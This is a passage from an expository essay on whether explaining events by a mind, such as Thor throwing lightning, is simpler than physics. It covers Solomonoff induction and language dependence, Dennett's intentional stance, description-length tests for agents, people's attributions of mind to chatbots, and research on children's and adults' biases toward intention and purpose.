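Supporters of Solomonoff's method often answer worries about which language to use by saying that evidence corrects a bad choice. Yudkowsky gives the example of a language that needs one bit to describe the hypothesis that each digit has a 99 per cent chance of being a 1, and 200 bits to describe a sensible rule that estimates the frequency of 1s from the digits so far. If the digits are half 1s and half 0s, each 1 favours the bad hypothesis by a factor of about two, and each 0 favours the sensible rule by a factor of about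 50. The bad hypothesis therefore loses a little over two bits per digit on average, so about 100 digits are enough to outweigh its initial advantage.

The villager's language, which has a brain built in, gives Thor a larger head start of almost 24,000 bits. If each recorded strike were twice as probable under the physics as under the story about Thor, it would take nearly 24,000 strikes to cancel that lead. A laboratory could supply that much evidence quickly, but a village might not see it in centuries. If the story says that Thor always acts exactly as Maxwell's equations require, no evidence can distinguish the two explanations, and the choice of language permanently determines which one is ahead.

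*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that a change of language can alter the starting weight of a hypothesis by a factor of up to 4^c. When c is 60 million, that factor is large enough to turn near certainty into near impossibility. Guarantees about average performance still keep their form, though their constants depend on the two languages.

A deeper difficulty arises because no computer can run Solomonoff's full method. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for why. Given any prediction program that a computer can run, a second program can check the probability it gives each possible next digit, write down one that got no more than a half, and repeat this forever. The sequence follows a definite rule, since a computer can generate it, but the prediction program never learns that rule.

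Solomonoff's defenders usually reply that a computer can approximate the method. But each approximation fails on some sequence of this kind, and two approximations may fail on different ones, so nothing guarantees that they will eventually agree, however much evidence they share. The choice of language would be harmless only with that guarantee, which belongs to the exact method that nobody can use. The villager has to use an approximation, which lacks it.

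Averaging over all languages does not remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that mixtures that include every universal machine yield the same class of starting weights as single machines do. Someone still has to decide how much each language counts. According to Sterkenburg, the prevailing view among Bayesians is that starting odds express assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. That seems correct as a general claim about starting odds, and it rules out any version of the fourth premise that says logic alone proves minds are complex.

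### How much of the premise survives

A measure that depends on the language can still give the same answer in every language anyone has good reason to use. Suppose that, in a plain language, the description of Thor is G bits longer than the description of the physics. Changing the language can shorten one description by at most c bits and lengthen the other by at most c bits, so it can reverse their order only if 2c is at least G.

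With the figures in the table, c would have to be about 30 million bits for a change of language to put Thor ahead. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits. Even if his estimate was a thousand times too low, switching between them would not be enough. If describing a mind took a hundred times fewer bits than the table lists, c would still have to be nearly 300,000 bits. A language that far from a plain one must have something very large built in, and to favour Thor, it would have to be something like a mind.

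This defence relies on the word "plain", which is no easier to define than "reasonable". Yudkowsky suggests that a reasonable machine is one that somebody could build from a few parts in our universe. That test is sensible, but it depends on what people have learned about our universe, so a critic who doubts that the world is basically physical need not accept it. A theist who thinks that reality comes with "import Mind" can say that a plain language is the wrong one. Counting bits cannot refute him, but it does show that he has put the mind into the language, and he must argue for it there just as he would if he had put it into the theory.

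Only a narrower version of the original premise holds. In any language that a short program can interpret, a humanlike mind takes far more bits to describe than the known laws of physics if it has to be assumed as a basic ingredient of the world. A person is still a simple explanation for a campfire, because the hunter already knows that people exist. The premise also doesn't show that the villager, who knew other people but no physics, was wrong to consider Thor. It counts most heavily against someone who knows that short laws can account for both lightning and brains, and who still wants to add a mind that those laws did not produce.

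## When assuming a mind gives the shorter description

A hunter who attributes smoke to a campfire can predict what will happen next. Whoever lit the fire probably wants warmth or a meal, so they will feed it for a while, and they may come out to look if somebody shouts. The hunter couldn't make these predictions from the smoke alone, but can make them by assuming a person with wants and knowledge. If enough of the predictions come true, the assumption saves more bits than it takes to state. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out when that happens.

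### Three ways to predict what something will do

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. Someone taking the physical stance finds out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores what the thing is made of and assumes it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails when the thing breaks. To predict what a clock filled with liquid helium will do, Dennett recommends returning to the physical stance.

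The intentional stance takes more steps. One treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to learn, and what it ought to want. Then one predicts that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. In chess this seldom identifies a single move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

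Dennett applies the stance to clams, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician explaining how to protect a water pump once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. The electrician's advice was to give it a better path and make that path obvious. The villager who blames Thor also explains lightning by what somebody wants, but the electrician can use his explanation to decide where to put the wire, and he doesn't have to assume any anger or memory of insults. Still, his explanation is no shorter than saying that current tends to follow the paths that conduct best, so describing lightning as wanting something saves very little.

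Anyone can apply the intentional stance to anything. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. From this we can correctly predict that it will stay put. He disqualifies the lectern because we already knew that, and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

### What a perfect physicist would miss

Dennett turns an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick into a story about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle. They don't need to talk about beliefs, just as an engineer doesn't when repairing a thermostat. If people count as having beliefs only because other people need that shortcut to predict what they will do, then whether anyone has beliefs seems to depend on the observer.

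Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's finger as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have reacted in much the same way. A Martian who didn't notice that all those movements are ways of ordering 500 shares would not understand the market.

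In another scene, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. An Earthling who hears her side of the call gathers that someone is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour and will buy wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after tracing the car through every junction, including one where the driver brakes and avoids a collision, so the Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian.

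The Martians could presumably use more physics to work out that other finger movements would have led to the same trades, but they lack a short way to state such facts. Ten years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used description length to make this idea precise. On his account, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone finds that description.

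Dennett's simplest example is a picture of 900 black and white dots. A program prints ten rows of ninety, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and then adds random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, stating the rule and the positions of the errors, at about ten bits each, takes far fewer. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, giving their positions one by one would take more than 2,000 bits. An efficient code could do it in about 730, so the pattern is still real by Dennett's test, though the saving is small. If half the dots are wrong, the rule saves nothing.

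Dennett moves from patterns of dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off, and a single rule sets each cell's next state. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and any other cell is off. In principle, a machine built on this grid could run any computer program, including one that plays chess. An observer who applied the rule cell by cell could predict the next chess move with certainty, but would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who recognised that the machine was playing chess could predict the move just by looking for a good one. That prediction could be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and wreck the machine.

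The chess description is far shorter, in large part because it leaves things out. "It will take the rook" doesn't give the state of any cell. Dennett accepts this, since people often want a description that keeps the pattern they care about and ignores the rest. The chess description is therefore compatible with the rule, and someone who sees a chess player on the grid can agree that the rule produces everything there. The villager, however, offers Thor as the cause of the lightning and has no lower level in mind.

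### A test for agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A device is a rule that gives a system's next action directly from what it has sensed and done so far. An agent is described by a goal, and one predicts its actions by working out which of them would best achieve that goal. M_d is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible devices, and M_g is its probability averaged over many possible goals. For an observer who starts with even odds,

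P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The devices choose each move from the previous move and the kind of cell in front. Each agent wants to reach one of the balloons, knows the map, and usually steps along a shortest path but sometimes makes a mistake. The table gives −ln M for four of their examples. A lower figure means the behaviour was more probable under the model.

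| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Nearly 300 million to one for a device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 944 to one for an agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to one for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to one for a device |

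For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the two figures differ by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. They are natural logarithms, so the odds in favour of an agent are e^6.85, or about 944 to one, which is a probability of 99.9 per cent. For the circling triangle, the difference is 19.47 in the other direction, so the odds against an agent are e^19.47, or about 286 million to one.

Dividing the figures by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts them to bits. The triangle has four possible moves, so listing 25 of them takes 50 bits. The device model takes 26 bits to describe the circles, and the agent model takes 54. The agent explanation fails here for the same reason the witch explanation did. No balloon explains why the triangle runs in circles, so the agent model has to treat many of the moves as mistakes, and its description ends up longer than the list.

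The random triangle shows a limit of the test. A list of its 100 moves takes 200 bits, while the device and agent models take about 204 and 208, so neither model shortens the description. The formula still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, because it allows only two answers. One therefore also needs to check that the winning model is shorter than the plain list.

The answer also depends on which agents one includes. In another example, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. When agents had to keep a single goal, the device model gave the shorter description, at 64.49 against 92.14 for the agent model. When agents could change goals, the agent model's figure fell to 30.30, making its description the shorter one. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition of agency relative, because the result reflects the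 observer's background knowledge and biases.

### Any behaviour fits some goal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a result close to the lectern joke. They describe a system by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. To interpret it as an agent, they imagine an environment, which represents what the system believes about the world, and a success signal, which represents what it wants. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, because agents can have false beliefs.

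Every system has a permissible reading, because one can always imagine an environment in which success is certain whatever the system does, so its actual behaviour is as good as any other. If a system never acts at random, there is also a reading on which its behaviour is the only best one. This reading assumes an environment that requires exactly the actions the system takes, where any departure makes success permanently impossible. On such a reading, a falling stone is treated as believing that it would fail if it fell any differently. A system that acts partly at random has no reading of this second kind, because its behaviour is a mixture of several fixed behaviours, each of which would do equally well.

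So being able to describe a thing by its goals and beliefs is no evidence that it is a special kind of thing. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for tests like the one Orseau and colleagues propose, and they admit that their own framework cannot yet be used to determine which readings are better. Description length gives at least a partial answer. The stone's supposed goal contains a full account of how the stone moves, so assuming the goal doesn't shorten the description. The same is true of the witch who likes one particular sequence. But "It wants the magenta balloon" is short, and it predicts a long series of moves around several walls.

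Orseau and colleagues keep such tailor-made goals out of their grid by allowing only four goals. A more general test would have to give longer goals less starting weight, as Solomonoff's method does for longer programs. But they point out a further difficulty. If the devices include every computer program, some of them contain a planner with a goal written in, so the best device description can be longer than the agent description by at most roughly the length of the planner. They suggest also counting running time, which would give such devices less starting weight.

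Even a good account of someone's mind may not be the only good one. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who each have a compact account of what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. Both accounts predict her well, but they sometimes disagree, and each man treats his own account's errors as noise. If neither account does better in the long run, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which one gives her real beliefs.

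Thermostats are a borderline case because, as Orseau and colleagues note, "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally long. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, which would allow terms like "wants" and "thinks" only when they group episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thirsty dog may whine at its owner, paw at a tap or walk to a pond, and "it wants water" covers all three. The rule would exclude thermostats, because a thermostat always does the same thing for the same mechanical reason. This seems right as a rule of thumb, though it will also allow these terms for some machines.

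### The behaviour and the thing that behaves

The calculation measures how well a goal predicts the moves of the agents on the grid, but it assumes that they have a map and can find the shortest path, without counting the information needed to describe either. An explanation that attributes the moves to a planner has to describe the planner too.

Suppose a route-finding program takes 2,000 bits. The straight walk to the balloon saved almost 10 bits over the device model, so a single walk doesn't justify the program. About 200 such walks would, because the description includes the program only once. Justifying a human mind, at the earlier rough figure of 60 million bits for a brain, would take about six million walks, or far fewer for an observer who already has to account for people. But no number of walks would make the human mind the better explanation, because the route-finder predicts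 them just as well. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence of an agent without supporting the anger and wounded pride that the villager ascribes to Thor.

The difference in length can be very large. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. "It wants to win at go" is much shorter, but only a predictor who can already find good moves in go can use it to predict an actual move. The predictor's own mind supplies the complexity that the description leaves out, as it did when the villager imagined being Thor.

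Two things can also behave alike but be very different inside. A program that works out chess moves by searching ahead could in principle play exactly like an immense table that lists a move for every position. A test based only on behaviour would give both the same result. Their behaviour would differ if an engineer changed the rules of the game, since the table would have no entries for the new positions. The LessWrong discussion *Grokking the intentional stance* similarly argues that predicting how AI systems will behave in unfamiliar situations requires further assumptions about how they work inside.

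In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) examine a machine's internal states as well as its behaviour. (A POMDP is a mathematical problem in which one has to act without seeing the full state of the world.) They ask whether an interpreter can assign a belief to each internal state so that, whenever an input changes the state, the new belief follows from the old one by Bayes' rule. The machine must also act in the best way given those beliefs and some goal. The beliefs can be false, as long as the machine updates them and acts on them consistently. This is stricter than only requiring the interpretation to fit the behaviour, but the goal and the imagined world are still part of the interpretation and need not exist anywhere in the machine.

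Millhouse (2021) proposes judging whether a pattern is real by how short a program could be and still interpret the physical system as having that pattern. On the grid of Conway's Game of Life, a fairly short program could translate groups of cells into chess moves. Finding the same game in the atoms of a lectern would require a program that already contained the moves. By this standard, the chess player is a real pattern on the grid but not in the lectern.

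### What people attribute to chatbots

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make all of these distinctions harder to apply. Engineers train them on vast amounts of human writing, and they can converse in ways that only people once could. Anyone with access to the model can write down every calculation it performs, but nobody could do those billions of sums by hand to predict a reply. It is far easier to predict a chatbot's answer to someone who asks how to boil an egg by assuming that it knows about eggs and wants to help.

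*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) suggests that people rely on a rule of thumb that fluent, responsive language comes from a mind. The rule worked well while only people produced such language. Even in the 1960s, users credited ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple pattern-matching program, with understanding and empathy.

But how people treat a machine is not a reliable guide to what they think it is. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) describes an experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which people rated a computer's performance more kindly when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on a different computer or on paper. They may have been polite out of habit, without supposing that the computer had feelings to hurt. With robots, people often go further and explain the robot's behavior by its beliefs and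 desires, especially if it makes eye contact or gestures.

In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people about the mental abilities of a range of beings, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers varied along two main dimensions, which they called agency and experience. Agency covers abilities such as planning, self-control and communication, and requires more than acting towards goals. Experience covers hunger, pain, pleasure and consciousness. People said the robot had some agency but very little experience. As Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, thinking that a system is competent does not imply thinking that it can feel anything.

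In an early survey that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, many people were willing to attribute some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and more frequent users attributed more. Using a chatbot may make it seem more conscious, or people who already find it lifelike may use it more.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether a message could change such beliefs. They made three videos, each under five minutes long and based on one of Dennett's three stances. One explained the mechanism that generates text, one presented language models as tools, and one presented them as companions with intentions. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one video or none, then asked them to rate on a seven-point scale to what extent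 language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

On average, people gave fairly high ratings to cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering (4.60), low ratings to capacities that Chen and colleagues call emotional (1.75), and very low ratings to bodily capacities such as feeling tired (1.12). The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities (5.00, compared with 4.47 among everyone else) and emotional capacities (2.15, compared with 1.62), but made no difference for bodily ones. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the capacities the video had mentioned, and it appeared again nine months later in a second study with 604 people.

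The groups don't exactly match Gray, Gray and Wegner's split. Chen and colleagues grouped the capacities by which ratings tended to go together, and "having intentions", "holding beliefs" and "having thoughts" were in the same group as the emotions. So people quite readily agreed that a language model knows and remembers things, but not that it believes or intends anything, although taking the intentional stance means attributing beliefs and intentions. Perhaps people use the stance to predict a chatbot but don't endorse it when asked directly.

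The video about the mechanism did not lower people's ratings of language models' mental capacities. This counts somewhat against Adleberg's suggestion that people who understand a system as a mechanism are unlikely to understand it as an agent. The ratings for emotions had little room to fall, but those for reasoning and memory could have fallen and stayed about the same. However, five minutes of video may not be enough for anyone to understand the mechanism.

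Rao and colleagues used a less direct measure. They had 59 Mandarin speakers read short exchanges in which one speaker says, for example, "I ate fried chicken all day today" and the other answers, "You ate so healthily!" The wording was the same for everyone, but about half the participants believed that the answers came from a person, and the rest that they came from an AI companion. Those who believed they came from a person took about 70 per cent of such answers as irony and 15 per cent as misunderstandings. Those who believed they came from an AI took about 55 per cent as irony and 39 per cent as misunderstandings.

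Rao and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. About half a second after the key word, ironic answers produced a larger response than literal ones. Researchers link this response to the effort of working out a non-literal meaning. The difference was 0.35 microvolts when people believed an AI had written the answers and 0.62 when they believed a person had. Rao and colleagues conclude that people take only a partial intentional stance towards AI.

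That may understate how much of a mind people were attributing to the AI. Calling an answer a misunderstanding still assumes that something was trying to understand. The participants may have treated the AI as an agent throughout, but a less competent one, as they might treat a person new to the language. Either way, they took more than half of the AI's ironic answers as deliberate jokes.

### What prediction leaves open

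In *True Believers*, Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if its behavior can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance, and that there is nothing more to having them. On his view, a chatbot that people can predict well enough in this way really has beliefs. He adds that only a system with rich connections to the world could meet this standard in practice. A thermostat's "beliefs" have so little connection to the world that an engineer could make them about water by attaching it to a water tank. Freire and colleagues instead describe the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what a system is really like, and many people use it that way.

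This account is much less plausible for experience than for belief. We can accept that no fact settles which of two good accounts gives Ella's real beliefs, but it is far harder to accept that no fact settles whether she is in pain, or that the answer depends on which description of her is shorter.

Readers also use the intentional stance on things that have no experiences. To guess what Sherlock Holmes will do in the next chapter, a reader asks what Holmes knows and wants, and often guesses right. The shortest description of the story includes a mind, but nobody infers that Holmes feels anything. Similarly, Murray Shanahan and colleagues, as reported by Freire and colleagues, suggest thinking of a language model's conversation as role-play. A model that has learned from human writing will be easiest to predict by imagining a human writer, whether or not the model is conscious. The comparison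 with Holmes is imperfect, because an author decides what Holmes does, while nobody chooses a chatbot's replies. But it does show that we may need to assume a mind to predict something that isn't conscious.

A chatbot's reports of feelings aren't strong evidence that it has them, either. Human writing is full of such reports, so a model that imitates it would probably produce them with or without feelings. A developer could also train the model to deny having feelings, and the denial would be just as uninformative.

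Philosophers who disagree about machine consciousness mostly disagree about what consciousness depends on. Functionalists think it depends on how a system is organised, so a machine with the right organisation would be conscious whatever it was made of. Some of them, including Chalmers, have argued that language models so far lack features that may be necessary, such as a unified agent behind the replies. Biological naturalists such as John Searle think consciousness depends on causal powers that brains have and that a computation might lack. A functionalist and a biological naturalist could both assume that a chatbot wants to help, predict its next reply equally well, and still disagree about whether it feels anything. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 3 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious,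 and 82 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 70 per cent chance that they would exist by 2100.

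## Whether people assume intention and purpose by default

Someone can decide to treat a chess program as a player who wants to win, because doing so predicts its moves. Several psychologists think that people often see intentions and purposes without deciding to. On their view, an explanation by intention or purpose comes to mind first, and people reject it only if they have the time, attention and knowledge to do so. This is a dual-process claim, in which a fast process supplies an answer and a slower one can override it. If it is right, a meteorologist may have the same first thought about a storm as the villager, and then dismiss it.

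If people assume intention and purpose by default, they should see more of both when they have to answer quickly. Young children should see more than adults, because they have not yet learned the explanations that would replace their first thought. People whose dementia has damaged their knowledge of those explanations should answer more like children. People should also take longer to reject an intention than to accept one.

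But hurry, inexperience and dementia make people worse at most tasks, so a rise in errors alone does not confirm the claim. The errors must mostly be cases of seeing intention or purpose where there is none, and they must increase more than errors on equally hard questions about something else.

### Acts that could be accidents

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, gave people sentences describing actions that can be done on purpose or by accident, such as "He set the house on fire", and asked which reading fitted best. People who had to answer quickly chose "on purpose" more often than people who could take their time. In a second study, people described the actions in their own words, without being reminded that an accident was possible. They gave more intentional readings, even for actions that are typically accidents, such as "She broke the vase".

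A third study used memory to test which judgements take more thought. One group judged whether the actions in 12 sentences were intentional, and another judged whether they were pleasant. The first group later remembered more of the sentences about unintentional actions. Rosset argues that people had to override an intentional reading before calling an action unintentional, and that the extra work made the sentence easier to remember.

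Rosset concludes that adults implicitly assume that all behaviour is intentional unless something changes their mind, and calls this the intentionality bias. Shortcogs, a website about biases in thinking, also describes an experiment by Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2010), in which people who had drunk alcohol saw more intention in ambiguous acts. Alcohol, like time pressure, may weaken the process that corrects this initial assumption.

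Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found instead that people who had to answer quickly were no more likely to call ambiguous actions intentional. They also answered faster and more consistently when the action was unintentional, although overriding a default assumption of intention should have slowed them down. One failure to find a difference could be due to chance, but the opposite of the predicted difference is harder to dismiss. Perhaps, though, the accidents in the experiment were more obvious than the deliberate acts.

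The grammar of the sentences may also have affected the answers. In "She broke the vase", the woman is the subject, and the subject of an English sentence is very often someone who acts deliberately. A hurried reader could rely on that pattern without having any general view of human behaviour. Someone who saw her elbow catch the vase would have much better evidence of whether she meant to break it.

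Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, suggest that people assume intention for concrete acts but reason more carefully when the same acts are described abstractly. Fifty-six students read about a rich businessman who gives $10 million to a school system for poor children. In one version he chooses to give the money, and in the other a gang has threatened to kill him unless he pays. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how intentionally he had done concrete things, such as writing the cheque, and more abstract things, such as helping the children. The threat lowered the ratings for the abstract descriptions from 5.68 to 2.44, but for the concrete ones only from 6.18 to 4.76.

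This shows that people take motives into account when they have time to think. It is weaker evidence for a bias about concrete acts, because people write cheques for 10 million dollars on purpose, and the students could have called the act intentional for that reason alone.

In a 2015 study, Robert Spunt, Meghan Meyer and Matthew Lieberman looked for evidence in the brain that people assume intention by default. Some brain regions are more active when people rest than when they do most tasks, and many of the same regions are active when people think about what others want or believe. People in a scanner answered questions about photographs, with pauses in between. When one of these regions, in the upper middle part of the frontal lobe, had been more active during a pause, people answered the next question faster if it was about someone's mental state, but not if it was another kind of question.

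The brain at rest may therefore prepare people to think about minds. But the experimenters asked the questions and the photographs were of people, so the result does not show whether anyone would look for a mind unprompted. Rosset's sentences have a similar limit. Someone who reads "He set the house on fire" already knows that a person did it and only has to judge whether he meant to. The villager has to decide whether anyone threw the lightning at all, so even a strong intentionality bias would not be enough to lead him to believe in Thor.

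### What children think rocks are for

Research on purpose is closer to the villager's problem, because much of it concerns things that nobody made. In a teleological explanation, something exists or happens for the sake of what it does. Educated adults accept such explanations for some things and not others. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen (2003) notes that they think ears exist for hearing much as brooms exist for sweeping, and that they presume an animal's behaviour serves a biological purpose even when that purpose is unknown, but they do not usually think that mountains are for climbing.

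Children often assume that things have a purpose. Kelemen calls this tendency promiscuous teleology, meaning that children use purpose to explain nearly everything. In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, Kelemen (1999) had schoolchildren choose between physical and purpose-based explanations, and they generally preferred the purpose-based ones. One such explanation was that rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch themselves on them when they itch.

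The children might have explained rocks by purpose only because they did not know how rocks form. Kelemen therefore began a second study by describing the physical process that produces such things. Only the fourth graders, who were about ten, showed any shift away from purpose. This suggests that younger children appeal to purpose even when they have another explanation. However, they may not have understood the physical explanation after hearing it once, and a child may reasonably prefer the answer that makes sense to her.

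Age alone does not seem to end the tendency. Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, studied Roma adults in Romania to separate the effects of age from those of schooling. Adults without formal schooling also explained nonliving parts of nature in terms of purpose.

In *Function, Goals, and Intention*, Kelemen (1999) suggests that the habit of seeing purposes in natural objects grows out of children's early understanding of agents. Children see people make and use objects for their own ends, and when they lack another explanation, they treat a rock or a cloud as if someone had made it too. On this account, thinking that a rock has a purpose is an extension of thinking about minds. Other psychologists hold that thinking in terms of purposes is basic and doesn't derive from thinking about minds. If they are right, a child can think that rocks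 are for scratching without even a vague idea of someone who wanted them to be.

### Scientists in a hurry

Adults might have learned to reject false purpose-based explanations, such as that the sun gives off heat because warmth nurtures life, but still think of them first. In 2009, Kelemen and Rosset asked undergraduates to judge whether explanations were good, with a strict time limit, a looser one or none. Students under time pressure accepted more false purpose-based explanations, but were not more likely to accept false physical ones.

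Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston used a similar task in 2013 to test physicists, chemists and geologists. Each person judged a hundred sentences true or false, either at high speed or without a time limit. The sentences were of five kinds:

| Kind of explanation | Number | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose in nature | 30 | Germs mutate in order to become drug resistant | False |
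| Physical cause | 20 | Soda fizzes because carbon dioxide escapes | True |
| Physical cause | 30 | Oceans have waves because they hold saltwater | False |
| Purpose of people or artefacts | 10 | Women wear perfume in order to smell pleasant | True |
| Purpose of people or artefacts | 10 | People chew in order to strengthen their jaws | False |

The 30 sentences about purpose in nature test whether people assume purpose by default, and the other 70 show whether they can read and judge explanations properly in the time allowed. Under time pressure, the scientists accepted markedly more of the 30 false explanations about purpose, with no matching rise in errors on the other sentences. Undergraduates did the same, but accepted more of these explanations overall.

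Kelemen and colleagues conclude that long education of any kind makes people accept fewer false purposes, and that specialising in science has no further effect. According to the British Psychological Society, academics in the humanities accepted no more false purposes than physical scientists did, and time pressure affected them in the same way.

Young, Laca and colleagues (2018), in *Can Science Beat Out Intuition?*, object that the scientists' expertise did not match the sentences. A physicist who works on string theory may have thought about moss or the ozone layer no more often than anyone else. The researchers tested the effect of teaching more directly, though with statements about life and matter instead of purpose. In their experiment, 138 undergraduates judged statements such as "mushrooms reproduce", which is true but goes against the intuition that living things move by themselves.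 The students then took a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter and judged more statements about both.

Before the lesson, the students were about 10 percentage points less accurate on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones. Afterwards, the gap was 4 points in the subject they had just studied, but had only fallen from 11 points to 9 in the other. When they answered correctly, they still took longer over the counterintuitive statements. That delay shrank by about 20 milliseconds in both subjects, so the lesson itself seems to have had no effect on it.

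The results fit the idea that people keep an early intuition even after they learn that it is wrong. They also suggest that purpose is not a special case. People also have trouble with questions about mushrooms and air, and a chemist can hesitate over whether air has weight without being tempted to think it has a mind.

### What Alzheimer's patients prefer

Dementia can damage knowledge that a person once had, so psychologists can compare patients with children who have yet to acquire it. Lombrozo and Zaitchik (2006), in *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease*, put ten why-questions to 17 patients, 12 healthy people of similar age and 12 young adults. Each question came with a purpose-based answer and a mechanistic one. When asked why the sun is so bright, for example, people could choose the needs of animals and plants, or chemical reactions on the sun. (The reactions are in fact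 nuclear, so neither answer was right.)

Four of the questions were about things like cars and eyes, which adults normally explain by their purpose. The other six were about things like trees and mountains, for which such an explanation is inappropriate. The patients chose purposes more often than the other groups did, and the difference was greatest on those six questions. On the first four, they chose the purpose more often than chance would predict, so they were not just guessing.

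Lombrozo and Zaitchik acknowledge that the patients might still have been undecided between the two answers to the other six questions. In the full study, published in 2007, Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik concluded that the patients systematically preferred explanations based on purpose. The researchers take this as a sign that adults never outgrow the childhood preference and that their knowledge of causes only suppresses it.

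Dementia seems to bring back other childhood ideas. Zaitchik and Solomon report in *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer's disease* that most patients said things like the sun and fire, which seem to act by themselves, were alive, and half said the same even of things like cars and lamps. Many healthy elderly people also said that the sun or fire was alive, so even without dementia the idea can come back, or perhaps never go away.

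The patients' answers fit two explanations of their preference for purpose. Perhaps purpose comes to mind first in everyone, and the patients could no longer override it. Or perhaps people choose whichever answer they still understand, and a patient who has forgotten about the Earth's crust can still understand what a mountain is good for. Only the first explanation requires healthy adults to think of purposes before causes.

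### A use without a designer

Even someone who believes that clouds are for raining may not believe that anybody designed them. In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, ojalehto, Waxman and Medin argue that statements like this often describe how living things depend on one another and on their surroundings. To an animal that needs water, clouds are for raining. Jays nest in pine trees, eat insects that would harm the trees, and spread the trees' seeds. Someone who says that the pines are there as homes for jays may be thinking of these relationships rather than a designer.

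They support this with evidence from indigenous communities whose members know a great deal about the natural world. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala readily say that animals help plants to grow by spreading their seeds. Menominee people in Wisconsin point out that a porcupine can kill a tree by stripping its bark, but helps the forest by letting in light. An experimenter who heard these statements out of context might count some of them as errors about purpose, although they are accurate ecology. People with such expertise are unlikely to be confused about what causes things in nature.

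This account also makes sense of some of the children's answers. When researchers asked preschoolers why birds go up in trees, the children mentioned food, nests and the birds' love of living there. These are the birds' own purposes, so the answers aren't evidence that the children saw birds or trees as things somebody had made.

A purpose-based explanation can also be correct without a designer. Lombrozo and Zaitchik note that adults tend to accept such an explanation when a thing's function helped bring it about. Eyes meet this condition because animals that could see better left more offspring. The condition rules out saying that mountains exist for climbing, since they would be there even if no one could climb them.

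Kelemen can answer the objection with a later experiment. In 2015, Elisa Järnefelt, Caitlin Canfield and Kelemen showed non-religious adults in the United States and Finland pictures of natural things and asked whether some being had purposefully made them. People said yes more often under time pressure. Relations between jays and pine trees can't easily explain that answer.

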